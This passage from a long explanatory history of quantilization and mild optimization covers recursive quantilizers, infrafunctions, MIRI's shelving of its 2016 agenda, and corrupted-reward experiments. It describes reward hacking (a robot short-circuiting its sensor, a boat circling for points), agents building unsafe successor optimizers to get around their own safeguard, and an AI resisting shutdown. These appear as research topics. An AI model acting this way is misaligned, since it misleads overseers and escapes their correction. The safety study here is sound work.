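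*Recursive Quantilizers II*, a later and more definite version, applies quantilization to question-answering systems. People supply an initial base distribution over these systems and an initial scoring function, and a quantilizer selects from those that score highest. The procedure then draws two of the selected systems independently, queries one for a better base distribution and the other for a better scoring function, and quantilizes again with their answers. It repeats this until another round would change nothing. No system evaluates itself, so each may catch another's mistakes.

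The end point would be stable by construction, but reaching it takes a chain of successors, and Demski found that quantilization protects such a chain poorly. If a random draw from the first distribution has probability $c$ of causing a catastrophe, each round can multiply that risk by as much as $1/q$. With $c$ at one in a million and $q = 0.01$, the upper bound on the risk reaches 1 after three rounds.

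The risk might not grow like this if each round produced systems that were much better at recognizing catastrophes. If the first round had a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong and every later round halved the chance, the total risk over infinitely many rounds would stay below one in 500. Demski saw that such an argument would help but did not see how to make it. Each reduction in risk would also be an estimate by the previous generation of systems, so one bad estimate could undermine every later round.

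Random choice is more dangerous in the recursive procedure than in a single decision, where a mediocre draw only lowers performance a little. In the recursive procedure, a poor scoring function selects a poor system, which then supplies the next base distribution or scoring function, and nothing corrects the error. Demski also worried that for every system with the values people intended, there might be many with different values that are just as coherent. If one candidate in a million has the right values and ten in a million have coherent wrong ones, then finding the right one requires a $q$ of about one in a million, while $c$ is ten times larger. The bound $c/q$ is then 10, which is useless as a limit on a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. By the end of the post he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point for his project.

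### Giving the agent a reason to stay random

The 2023 essay *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* addresses whether an agent could have a motive to keep choosing randomly. It starts with a theorem that, under an ordinary utility function, a random mixture of options is optimal only if every option in the mixture is optimal. An agent that values outcomes by a single utility function and sometimes picks a lower-scoring action can therefore do better, by its own standard, if it always picks a highest-scoring one. If this held for every possible agent, no design that relies on random choice could survive in an agent able to rewrite itself.

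The essay's answer is to replace the utility function with an infrafunction. This is a set of utility functions, and the agent judges any way of behaving by whichever function in the set rates it lowest. The set for a quantilizer contains every function $V$ that is close to the proxy $U$ on average over the base distribution:

$$\sum_a D(a)\,\lvert U(a) - V(a)\rvert \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The agent thus treats its proxy as permanently corrupted, and assumes only that the corruption is small where the base distribution puts most of its probability. For an agent that takes action $a$ with probability $S(a)$, the worst-case value is

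$$\mathbb{E}_S[U] \;-\; \epsilon \,\max_a \frac{S(a)}{D(a)}$$

This has the same form as Kosoy's expression, with actions in place of states, and quantilizing maximizes it. As in the adversary game behind Taylor's theorem, an agent that chooses at random among many equally good actions scores much higher on the infrafunction than one that always takes the same action, even though the two have the same ordinary expected utility. The random agent would therefore lower its score by rewriting itself to be predictable.

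Other assumptions about the errors lead to other degrees of mildness. The essay generalizes the limit on corruption to

$$\left(\sum_a D(a)\,\lvert U(a) - V(a)\rvert^{r}\right)^{1/r} \le\; \epsilon$$

and proves that the best response multiplies the base probability of each action by a constant times $\max(U(a)-b,\,0)^{r-1}$, where $b$ is a threshold. At $r = 1$ every action above the threshold gets the same boost, which is quantilization. At $r = 2$ an action three times as far above the threshold gets three times the boost. As $r$ goes to infinity, the condition becomes a limit on the error of every single action, and the agent takes the best action that the base distribution allows. Maximizing is reasonable, in other words, for an agent whose score is never wrong by more than a small amount.

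The essay then proves that, from the standpoint of the starting agent, following a suitably updated infrafunction is at least as good as switching to any other objective. This gives the agent a reason to keep its infrafunction, which the agent reconsidering at noon lacked. To make the update after observing some history, the agent multiplies each utility function in its set by the probability of that history, then adds a constant for what it earns, by that function, in the histories that did not happen.

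The constant is strange because it makes the agent's behaviour depend on what it would have done had things gone otherwise. Suppose the true utility function is either $V_1$ or $V_2$, and a fair coin decides the agent's situation. On heads, its policy earns 10 by $V_1$ and nothing by $V_2$. On tails, it can choose between a first action with the same payoffs and a second that earns nothing by $V_1$ and 10 by $V_2$. An agent that remembers the heads branch takes the second action on tails, so it expects 5 by either function. An agent that considers only the tails branch mixes the two actions evenly, and expects 7.5 by $V_1$ but only 2.5 by $V_2$. Its worst case is half as good because it ignores what its policy earns by $V_1$ on heads. Designers would have to build an agent that keeps track of such branches, which the essay describes as an undesirable property of the theory.

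### The reply to infrafunctions

A commenter on the essay liked infrafunctions as a description of mild agents but argued that they do not explain the stability. In the commenter's view, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the limit on corruption is true. Suppose that some policy would build an optimizer whose results are worse than the proxy score by an amount $L$, and that it has base probability $p$. This policy alone contributes $pL$ to the average error, so $pL$ is at most $\epsilon$. The quantilizer therefore chooses it with probability at most

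$$\frac{p}{q} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{qL}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $L = 10{,}000$ and $q = 0.01$, that is one in 10,000. The argument applies to agents that act over many steps, as long as they draw each action from the original distribution over policies. On this account, most of the difficulty is in finding a base distribution for which the limit holds.

The two sides mean somewhat different things by stability. In the essay, an agent is stable if it has no incentive to change its objective. The commenter calls an agent stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around its own safeguard, such as building an optimizer without that safeguard. The commenter's meaning is more relevant to safety, since an agent could keep its objective and still delegate the work to something dangerous.

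Another participant thought the mathematical argument might not apply to a real agent. A quantilizer acts as if corruption is small under its base distribution, but that may be false. If every action in the base distribution made the agent stop being a quantilizer, it would stop being one at the first draw. This participant had been imagining a base distribution of human behaviour in a narrow setting, such as what a person can do through a particular user interface, where few actions create new agents. The first commenter thought this would restrict the agent's abilities too much, and asked how anyone could learn that the distribution was safe without running it many times, including its dangerous behaviour.

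A broader distribution brings back the problem with $p$. The first commenter wrote that simple distributions over policies do not clearly separate those that create optimizers from those that don't, so most of the probability in the highest-scoring region belongs to policies that create one. Infrafunctions could help a little, because designers could draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and let the worst case get worse whenever a plan crosses one. An agent that foresaw its successor crossing a boundary would then count that against building the successor. But if the boundaries apply to what happens in the world, and not just to the agent's own policies, the agent also has a reason to stop people from creating unfamiliar situations.

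### What survives of the objection

Armstrong's argument does not apply to quantilizers because it depends on a rule that treats all acceptable plans alike, which the density ratio does not allow. The infrafunction theorem also contradicts the claim that random choice can never be stable, since it describes an agent that prefers to keep choosing randomly.

The remaining objection is that selection can accumulate when a quantilizer builds another quantilizer, even though this seems to be what a stable agent should do. If the second takes the first one's behaviour as its base distribution and draws from the top tenth again, the combined density ratio can reach 100. After ten generations it can reach ten billion, even though every agent in the chain is a 0.1-quantilizer. For this reason, Yudkowsky asks on the LessWrong page for a stable degree of mildness. Building a second AGI that optimizes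 hard should count as optimizing hard, even if building it was easy, and so should deliberately creating other optimizing processes inside the agent or in its environment.

A single draw over whole policies meets this requirement in theory, because the policy includes whatever the agent builds and everything that follows from it. To use this approach, designers would need a base distribution in which even the best policies rarely create dangerous optimizers. They would also need a practical way for the agent to choose its next action without first evaluating all those policies. The commenter who defended the ordinary quantilizer listed both problems as unsolved.

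## How and why MIRI put the agenda aside, 2017–2018

Most of the work on these objections came after MIRI had scaled back the programme that listed mild optimization as an open problem. MIRI scaled it back in July 2017, fourteen months after the launch, when two of the three researchers who had moved to the programme were leaving and the third was going on leave. At the time, MIRI linked its change of priorities to staff turnover. More than a year later, it added that the work had looked harder to make progress on than its other research.

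### The plan of April 2017

MIRI's priorities had begun to change before the departures. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that the organisation's senior staff now expected AGI sooner than they used to. They cited the money and talent moving into AI, the leading groups openly aiming at AGI, and AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, without a new conceptual breakthrough. Their timelines had shifted only modestly. MIRI's researchers disagreed with one another, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

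MIRI concluded that its research would have to produce results sooner to be useful, and that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning. The 2016 agenda was meant for AGI of that kind, but in its research plans for the year MIRI mentioned the agenda by name only in a footnote about how to classify it.

MIRI planned instead to explore some new directions, which it called very preliminary, and to keep that work private until at least late 2017. It was unsure which of its results might help people build AGI sooner, which would leave less time for safety research. Privacy would also spare researchers from weighing that risk for every finding.

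By then Taylor, who led the 2016 programme, was also working with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on how a reasoning procedure can give rise to subagents with goals of their own. Their example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program. MIRI thought this problem was closest to a topic in the 2014 agenda.

The April post also included ratings that Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, gave its public research. A 1 meant limited progress, a 3 modest progress and a 5 sizable progress. Each rating reflected the largest technical result in an area, so ten small results earned no higher a rating than one.

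| Research area | 2015 (predicted) | 2016 (predicted) | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a more intelligent successor) | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

MIRI classified most research on the 2016 agenda as error tolerance or value specification, the two areas with the lowest ratings. The rating for error tolerance had been two points lower than predicted two years in a row.

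These numbers are weaker evidence against the agenda than they look. The programme did not exist in 2015, and in 2016 it ran for only eight months, with a small team that also worked on the 2014 agenda. The scale was also severe. If MIRI counted Taylor's 2015 quantilizer paper under error tolerance, it rated the theorem that no other rule has a better guarantee as "limited" progress. The forecasts for 2017 depended on how many hours researchers would put into each area as well as on how easy Soares thought the problems were, so a forecast of 1 could mean that the problems were hard or that hardly anyone would be working on them.

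### Three researchers leave the programme

On 4 July 2017, MIRI published *Updates to the research team, and a major donation*, which opened with news of a $1.01 million gift from a cryptocurrency investor. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI also announced in the post that it was scaling back the 2016 agenda because LaVictoire and Taylor were leaving and Critch was taking a leave of absence.

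Three weeks later, MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that research priorities had "shifted somewhat". MIRI linked this to the two departures and to the arrival of four full-time researchers: Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. Critch was not listed as leaving. He had therefore stopped working on the programme by July 2017, even though he had not formally left MIRI.

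That left only Yudkowsky of the agenda's four authors. The programme had also included Ryan Carey, who later wrote the paper on quantilization and specification gaming. A MIRI (2016) newsletter had announced that he was joining the machine learning team as an assistant research fellow. In 2017 Carey published a paper arguing that an AI system that is uncertain about people's values might not let them switch it off if its beliefs about those values are badly wrong. The paper's subject is close to the agenda's last topic, so some related work continued after the programme shrank.

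Taylor explained her decision to stop in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, which uses the initials of the agenda's title. She wrote that it was a personal statement and did not represent MIRI's official position or speak for her collaborators. She traced the agenda to her conclusion, around March 2016, that AI safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning systems. She still described it as a project at MIRI, so her decision to stop was separate from any decision by MIRI to end it.

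Her account of the origins agrees with what Soares said in a public question-and-answer session in 2016. He described Taylor's programme as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own views of the problem, not as a change in MIRI's strategy. He, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had drafted the 2014 agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers. Newer staff drafted the 2016 agenda, and when they left, MIRI lost the people whose views it expressed.

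It is only partly fair to say that MIRI dropped the agenda quietly. MIRI announced the change within weeks of the departures becoming public, and Taylor explained her position publicly. But the announcement appeared under a title about staff news and a donation, and MIRI did not give its own judgement of how the research had gone until sixteen months later.

### What MIRI said in 2018

That judgement is in MIRI's review of 2017 (MIRI, 2018), which it delayed until November 2018 so that it could refer readers to a newly finished statement of strategy. MIRI acknowledged "a reduction in our focus" on the 2016 agenda. It still regarded the problems as highly important and returned to them regularly, but it had so far found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research agendas. In the section on finances, it added that the researchers who had been working on the agenda had moved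 on to other projects "on good terms". That is MIRI's description, and Taylor later wrote publicly about a bad experience she had late in her time there and afterwards.

By this time the agenda no longer had its own category in MIRI's plans. In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) had adopted four new headings from Garrabrant and placed most of the 2016 agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of handing a task to another agent that one can trust to do it as intended. Garrabrant also took over the yearly forecasts from Soares, starting with MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

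The review of 2017 gives robust delegation a 4 for the year, against a prediction of 1. Most of the 2016 agenda belonged under that heading, but the 4 does not necessarily mean that the agenda had done very well. The heading's progress ratings for 2015 and 2016 (3 and 4) and its forecast for 2017 (1) are the same as those for Vingean reflection in the earlier table. The low ratings for error tolerance do not appear under the new headings.

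The score of 4 mostly reflects work from outside the programme. MIRI credited it to progress on the tiling problem, which concerns agents that build successors like themselves, and to a clearer understanding of Goodhart's law. Other work on its list included Carey's paper and a framework by Kosoy for learning values from people. The research on Goodhart's law is relevant to mild optimization because it classifies the ways a proxy can fail, but it doesn't provide a design for an agent that optimizes less hard.

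### Departures, difficulty and competing work

The loss of staff explains the timing best. Three people had chosen and carried out the agenda, and it could hardly continue at the same pace once all three had stopped working on it. Their loss doesn't explain why MIRI never rebuilt the team, because MIRI had plenty of money. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. It spent just under $2.1 million, below its central estimate of $2.25 million, and named the departure of the agenda's researchers as the largest cause of the difference.

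MIRI used its stronger position to hire for other work. In December 2017, it announced the first two software engineers hired under the new plan and a goal of hiring about ten research staff over two years, most of them engineers. It wanted people who could implement experiments, whereas its earlier research had required people who could work out their own approach to an abstract problem. MIRI later wrote that researchers had more guidance about what to try next in the new work than under the 2014 agenda, so it could relax its demands on new staff. Replacing Taylor would probably have been harder, since the 2016 agenda had so little earlier research to build on.

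MIRI had also begun planning the new directions by April, two or three months before it announced the departures, and Taylor had already taken up a different problem. The change in direction may therefore have contributed to the departures, although MIRI's announcements do not establish that.

It is less clear how much weight to give the difficulty of the work. Difficulty fits the lack of early results on mild optimization and Soares's low ratings. But a programme with few researchers produces few results even if its problems are manageable, so the low ratings could reflect either difficulty or neglect. MIRI also said only that it had found the agenda less obviously tractable than its other agendas "thus far", which is a reason to work on the others first but doesn't imply that the problems have no solution.

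*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2017), a donor-oriented survey published that December, suggests that MIRI had less machine learning work to abandon than the 2016 announcements implied. The reviewer had thought MIRI's turn toward machine learning was a mistake, but found that the shift had been smaller than expected and that most of what MIRI published still belonged to agent foundations. The reviewer welcomed this because hardly anyone outside MIRI would do this research, but was also sorry that Taylor had left and thought she had done good work.

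The reviewer counted only finished papers and gave no credit for forum posts, which could miss a young programme's output. But when the reviewer asked MIRI for its main achievements of the year, MIRI named forum posts on how game-playing agents can form stable models of one another, a question from the 2014 agenda rather than the 2016 one. MIRI still covered the 2016 agenda in its three research workshops in 2017, along with the 2014 agenda and Christiano's research.

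The survey also gives a reason to doubt that MIRI's funders pushed it away from machine learning. The Open Philanthropy Project awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017, largely because a reviewer was impressed by its work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The grant rewarded the older agenda, but it came in October, according to the *Timeline*, three months after MIRI had scaled back the newer one.

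### Why shorter timelines did not save the agenda

MIRI scaled back its machine learning agenda just after deciding that AGI was likely to come sooner and to look more like machine learning. This is the hardest thing to explain, because the agenda was made for those conditions. In a 2016 discussion of its funding, MIRI had described the agenda as based on a relatively pessimistic scenario in which there might not be much time before AGI, and AI systems might not be much more principled than the deep learning systems of the day. By April 2017, MIRI considered that scenario more likely.

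One answer is that a problem can become more relevant but a worse use of time. Suppose the chance that AGI will resemble machine learning rises from 40% to 60%, while researchers lower their estimate that a year on the agenda will produce something useful from 10% to 5%. The chance that the work is both relevant and useful then falls from 4% to 3%. These numbers are invented, but MIRI had said that shorter timelines would affect which research could produce results in time, and a broad theoretical programme with few results so far was unlikely to succeed quickly.

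MIRI's December 2017 strategy suggests another answer. MIRI wrote that it did not expect most approaches to AGI to be alignable after the fact without several years of delay. It wanted developers to start with designs that were easy to understand, so that they could account for what every part of the system was doing. The 2016 agenda instead took the kind of system as given. If MIRI was right about the delays, a shorter timeline made it more urgent to influence which kind of system people built, and left less time to make an unsuitable kind safe.

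One research direction MIRI described in 2018 fits this reasoning closely. The aim was to find new low-level foundations for optimization, designed to be transparent and easy to align, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern machine learning systems by making many small corrections. Researchers pursuing this would have little use for an agenda about making gradient-trained systems safe.

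MIRI kept the goal that mild optimization had served. In the same December appeal, it wrote that the most likely route to a good outcome was task-based AGI, which would carry out a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, enough to end the period of greatest danger. It wanted developers to give such a system the bare minimum of capabilities. In April, MIRI had also planned to write about ways to limit the scope of an AGI system's problem-solving. A task-based system would still need to stop when its task was done, so mild optimization was still a problem to solve after the team working on it had left.

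### What secrecy leaves unknown

Outsiders can only partly check these explanations, because MIRI published less and less of its research. MIRI dated this change to early 2017. In April 2017, it planned to keep some exploratory work private temporarily. By November 2018, it had decided to keep new results private by default, and its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) directed readers to Soares's explanation of why.

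Someone at MIRI could have worked on mild optimization privately during these years without the work appearing in a list of publications. MIRI's remark that it regularly returned to the agenda's problems is compatible with that. The comparison behind "less obviously tractable" is also impossible to verify, because some of the research on the other side was private.

The main facts do not depend on publications, however. MIRI's statement that it had reduced its focus on the agenda described how its researchers spent their time, so it would have covered private work too. The ratings for 2015 and 2016 cover years before the secrecy policy began, and although MIRI had kept some research private earlier, secrecy cannot explain much of the poor record on error tolerance in those years.

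Even before the policy became general, the reviewer of the donor survey warned that if MIRI kept presenting its results as forum posts instead of papers, it might do valuable research that outsiders were increasingly unable to judge. MIRI's review has only one sentence on the prospects of the 2016 agenda, and it is a comparative one, so outsiders who want a view from inside the team have to turn to Taylor's personal statement.

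### The directions that replaced it

In November 2018 MIRI presented its new work under the name "deconfusion". MIRI (2018) explained that its goal had long been to resolve enough basic confusions about alignment and intelligence for people to think clearly about the technical risks of AI before it could cause a catastrophe. The new work relied much more on programming and experiments than MIRI's earlier research had. MIRI also continued its 2014 agenda in an expanded form under the title "Embedded Agency", which refers to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

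The new directions were MIRI's main focus for about three years. At the end of 2020, MIRI (2020) reported Soares's verdict that they had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep the organisation's main efforts there. MIRI was looking for other plans. This makes its 2017 judgement look less reliable, because it had moved people and money toward research that also did not work. It does not show that the 2016 agenda would have done better with the same resources.

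The public research that MIRI found most interesting that year came from other lines of work, including Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under worst-case uncertainty by Kosoy and Alex Appel. The infrafunctions that give a quantilizer a reason to stay random belong to the same line of thought, so one of the better answers to a question from the 2016 agenda came from theoretical work that MIRI had not organised around that agenda.

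In 2023 Malo Bourgon, who had been running MIRI's daily operations, became its chief executive. MIRI's announcement of the change said it would continue to support various technical research programmes, but that this was no longer its top priority. It turned to policy and public communication. The *Timeline* records a new technical AI governance team in April 2024 and, in May, a communications strategy aimed at stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. A member of the communications staff at MIRI (2024) said it still did some alignment research, but much less than before.

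MIRI's 2024 summary of its strategic history omits the 2016 agenda. It goes directly from agent foundations, MIRI's focus from 2013, to the engineering-heavy directions of 2017 to 2020. This is consistent with Soares's description of the programme in 2016 as the project of some new researchers, and with the view from outside MIRI that it had changed the institute's published work very little.

The agent foundations researchers, including Garrabrant, left in June 2024 to work independently. One participant in a discussion of that month's MIRI newsletter (2024) reported that a new network had applied for funding for several former members but received only relatively small amounts. The teams behind both the 2014 and 2016 agendas had left MIRI, and anyone who wanted to develop quantilizers further would have to do it elsewhere.

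## Tests of quantilization, 2017–2019

Researchers outside MIRI were already working on quantilizers when the institute scaled back its 2016 agenda. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., May 2017) studied agents whose reward is sometimes wrong and tested a quantilizer in a small simulated world. Two years later, Carey tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people playing games. In both sets of tests, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the proxy utility. Only Carey compared them with plain imitation, and those results were mostly disappointing.

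### Rewards that an agent cannot check

Everitt and colleagues, who worked at the Australian National University and DeepMind, studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true reward and an observed reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, and a state is corrupt if its observed reward differs from its true reward. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a real case, a boat-racing program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score and losing every race.

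Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows which rewards are real. They first prove that no agent can do well without some assumption about the corruption. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ but the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so the more true reward it collects in one, the less it collects in the other. If the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it cannot tell whether the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

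They therefore assume that at most $m$ of the $N$ states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state. High rewards are common, with at least half of the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on.

Even in such a world, an agent that maximizes observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. After exploring, the careful agent still settles on the state that looks most promising, which may be corrupt. With 25 states, either agent can have an average regret of 0.96 per step, where the maximum is 1.

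### Quantilizing over states

The quantilizer in this model moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays. In Taylor's terms, the base distribution is uniform over states, and $q$ is the share of states that meet the threshold.

The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Because high rewards are common, at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states should pass the threshold. At most $m$ of these are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most $m/((1-\delta)N)$. In the worst case, a corrupt state is worth nothing and every other state that passes is worth exactly $\delta$, so

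$$\text{average true reward} \;\ge\; \delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

Raising $\delta$ makes the honest states in the draw more valuable but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, which gives

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/N}\right)^2$$

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold $\delta$ | Guaranteed average true reward |
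|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Choosing at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer would select, as in the shower and lagoon examples. It would gain nothing if corruption were spread randomly across states. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs. Programmers often shuffle the list first so that no ordering can reliably trigger the slow case.

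Ordinary learning agents also act at random some of the time, but without the same effect. Suppose a world has two states, an honest one worth slightly less than 1 and a corrupt one that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. One action leads to the honest state and 99 lead to the corrupt one. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, because the best-looking actions lead there and so do most random ones. A quantilizer that chooses among states picks each one half the time, however many actions lead to it. It would lose this advantage if each of the 99 actions led to a different corrupt state.

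The method also requires exploration to be harmless. The agent has to visit every state before it chooses, so it will stand in the shower at least once, and the method would fail if a state caused a disaster on the first visit. The assumption that the agent can always leave a state excludes such traps. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that the agent can stay in a state usually fails outside toy problems.

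They also define a general quantilizer for worlds where an agent must keep moving to collect reward. Many of the highest-scoring policies in such a world might get their reward from the same corrupt state, so drawing from them at random would not work. The general quantilizer instead assigns each policy it considers a separate set of states that supply that policy's reward, and favours policies with larger sets. A policy that earns its reward in twenty states is unlikely to depend entirely on corrupt ones. Kosoy's quantilal control similarly takes into account how much time a policy spends in each state.

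The guarantee for this version can be very weak. An agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewards gets little from any one state, so the threshold has to be close to zero. The agent also has to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state. Everitt and colleagues say the definition is unsuitable for practical use and leave an efficient approximation as an open problem.

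They treated quantilizing as an option for when better information is unavailable. An agent that can learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful, can compare the answers. It can work out all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a trusted state or from more than $2m$ states, since corrupt observations are then always in the minority. In the shorter conference version, they warned that the quantilizer may lose much more reward when there are many corrupt states or few good ones, but still called it a promising modification of a standard agent.

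### The gridworld experiment

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles, one of which was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. They compared the quantilizer with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent learns the value of each action in each state. One version took a random action 10% of the time. The other, softmax, chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimated values.

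| Agent | True reward, 1 goal tile | True reward, 2 goal tiles | True reward, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, where it observed an average reward of about 0.92 but received almost no true reward. With four goal tiles, the quantilizers observed nearly the same average reward, between 0.915 and 0.926, and most of it was true reward.

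The results with two and four goal tiles are close to what the definition implies. With four, the quantilizer should choose among five tiles, one of them corrupt, and average $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. It ends up on the corrupt tile one time in five, compared with one in 25 for a random tile, and this fivefold increase in risk is the most that Taylor's bound allows for $q = 0.2$. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. In most runs the agent settles on a goal tile, but in the rest it stays on the corrupt one indefinitely, which would be a poor result if that tile stood for a disaster.

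With one goal tile, the agent's average reward fell from 0.378 at the lowest threshold to 0.049 at the highest, where it was almost always on the corrupt tile. This is harder to explain, because no tile has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9. The same two tiles should therefore qualify at all three thresholds, and the agent should earn about 0.45 at each. Chance can't account for so large a difference over 100 runs, so the program apparently did not implement the definition exactly.

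The main theorem also doesn't cover this experiment, because it requires high rewards to be common and most of the tiles are nearly worthless. The experiment shows that a quantilizer can do well when good states only modestly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilizer would do well in the boat race because circling scored only about 20% more than winning. By accepting an observed score about 20% lower, the agent could choose from a large range of winning policies.

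### Carey's robust reward problem

Carey considered quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety but thought the field had paid it little attention. He suspected that researchers weren't clear about which formal problem it solves that other algorithms do not. As an example of the method being used without much analysis, he cited work on planning by Mishra and colleagues (2017), who had independently arrived at the same idea. Their agent ranked plans by how well a learned world model predicted they would turn out, but Mishra's team did not explain in much detail why the approach worked.

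Carey responded by defining a "robust reward problem" with four parts: a set of actions, a proxy utility $U$, a distribution $D$ of human demonstrations, and a family of possible implicit rewards. The implicit reward $I$ is everything that the designers care about and the proxy leaves out, so an action's true value is $U + I$. $I$ is negative for an action with hidden harms and positive for one with hidden benefits. The agent knows $U$ and $D$ but not which $I$ in the family is correct.

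The demonstrations are $k$-adequate if their average implicit reward is no lower than $-k$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[I] \;\ge\; -k$$

The demonstrator may therefore do some harm that the proxy misses, but not much on average. The agent's task is to choose the strategy $S$ with the best result in the worst case:

$$\max_S \;\min_{I:\; \mathbb{E}_D[I] \,\ge\, -k} \;\mathbb{E}_S[U + I]$$

Taylor's theorems cover the case where $I$ is never positive. Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee when hidden benefits are also possible.

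**Hidden benefits have a limit.** Suppose no action is more than $B$ better than its proxy score, while hidden costs can be of any size. Quantilizing still has the best guarantee, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,B$$

The last term can be large even if $B$ is small. In the earlier worked example, the 0.01-quantilizer had an average score of 10 and a guaranteed value of 9, assuming that no action has a hidden benefit. If actions can be 0.1 better than they look, the guarantee falls to about −0.9. The 99% of actions the quantilizer never takes could each have a hidden benefit of 0.1, so the top 1% could have an average hidden cost of 10.9 without making the demonstrations look any worse on average.

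**Hidden costs have a limit.** Suppose that no action is more than $L$ worse than its score, but hidden benefits can be any size. A maximizer is guaranteed its highest score minus $L$, and imitation is guaranteed the demonstrations' average score minus $k$. One of these two strategies always has the best guarantee. A quantilizer with $q$ below 1 does worse because an adversary can put the full cost $L$ on every action the quantilizer takes and offset it with benefits on the actions the quantilizer has ruled out. With the numbers from the worked example and an $L$ of 50, the maximizer is guaranteed 50, imitation 0.54 and the 0.01-quantilizer −40. If $L$ is 10,000, imitation has the best guarantee.

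Carey's theorem for this case, as printed, limits every strategy to the lower of the two guarantees. This can't be right, because imitation and maximizing each achieve their own guarantee. But the proof supports the conclusion he draws from the theorem, because it shows that a strategy's worst case is at most a weighted average of the two guarantees, which can't exceed the higher one.

If neither hidden costs nor hidden benefits have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Suppose a demonstrator chooses equally often between two actions, and an agent takes the first one 51% of the time. If the first action has a hidden cost of a million and the second a hidden benefit of a million, the demonstrator breaks even on average but the agent loses 20,000. An adversary could make these amounts arbitrarily large, so even this slight departure from the demonstrations can produce an unlimited expected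 loss.

| Implicit reward | Imitation | Quantilizing, $q$ below 1 | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited above | Guaranteed | Best guarantee, at a suitable $q$ | No guarantee if the demonstrations never include its action |
| Limited below | Guaranteed, sometimes best | Guaranteed, but never the best choice | Guaranteed, sometimes best |
| No limits | Guaranteed | No guarantee | No guarantee |

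The value of quantilizing thus depends on which case matches the task. Carey thought it unrealistic to limit the harm an action can do. For a fully general autonomous agent, he thought the case without limits was the right model because of the butterfly effects Taylor had described. For narrower tasks, he left open whether it is reasonable to assume that hidden benefits are limited. Designers would have to put everything important into the score or the demonstrations, and a modest improvement on the demonstrator would have to be enough.

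A lost benefit can also be less serious than a hidden cost. If people notice that a quantilizer has stopped doing something useful, they can switch it off and add the missing benefit to the score. They cannot do this for benefits they never noticed, but losing those would leave them no worse off than they expected.

### Three games with the wrong score

Carey's paper appeared at a Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. EasyChair's *SafeML2019* (2019) lists the workshop for 6 May in New Orleans, and the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) includes the paper among those on value alignment.

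Carey adapted three standard environments so that the agent received one score while he judged it by another. He also collected demonstrations of people playing each game.

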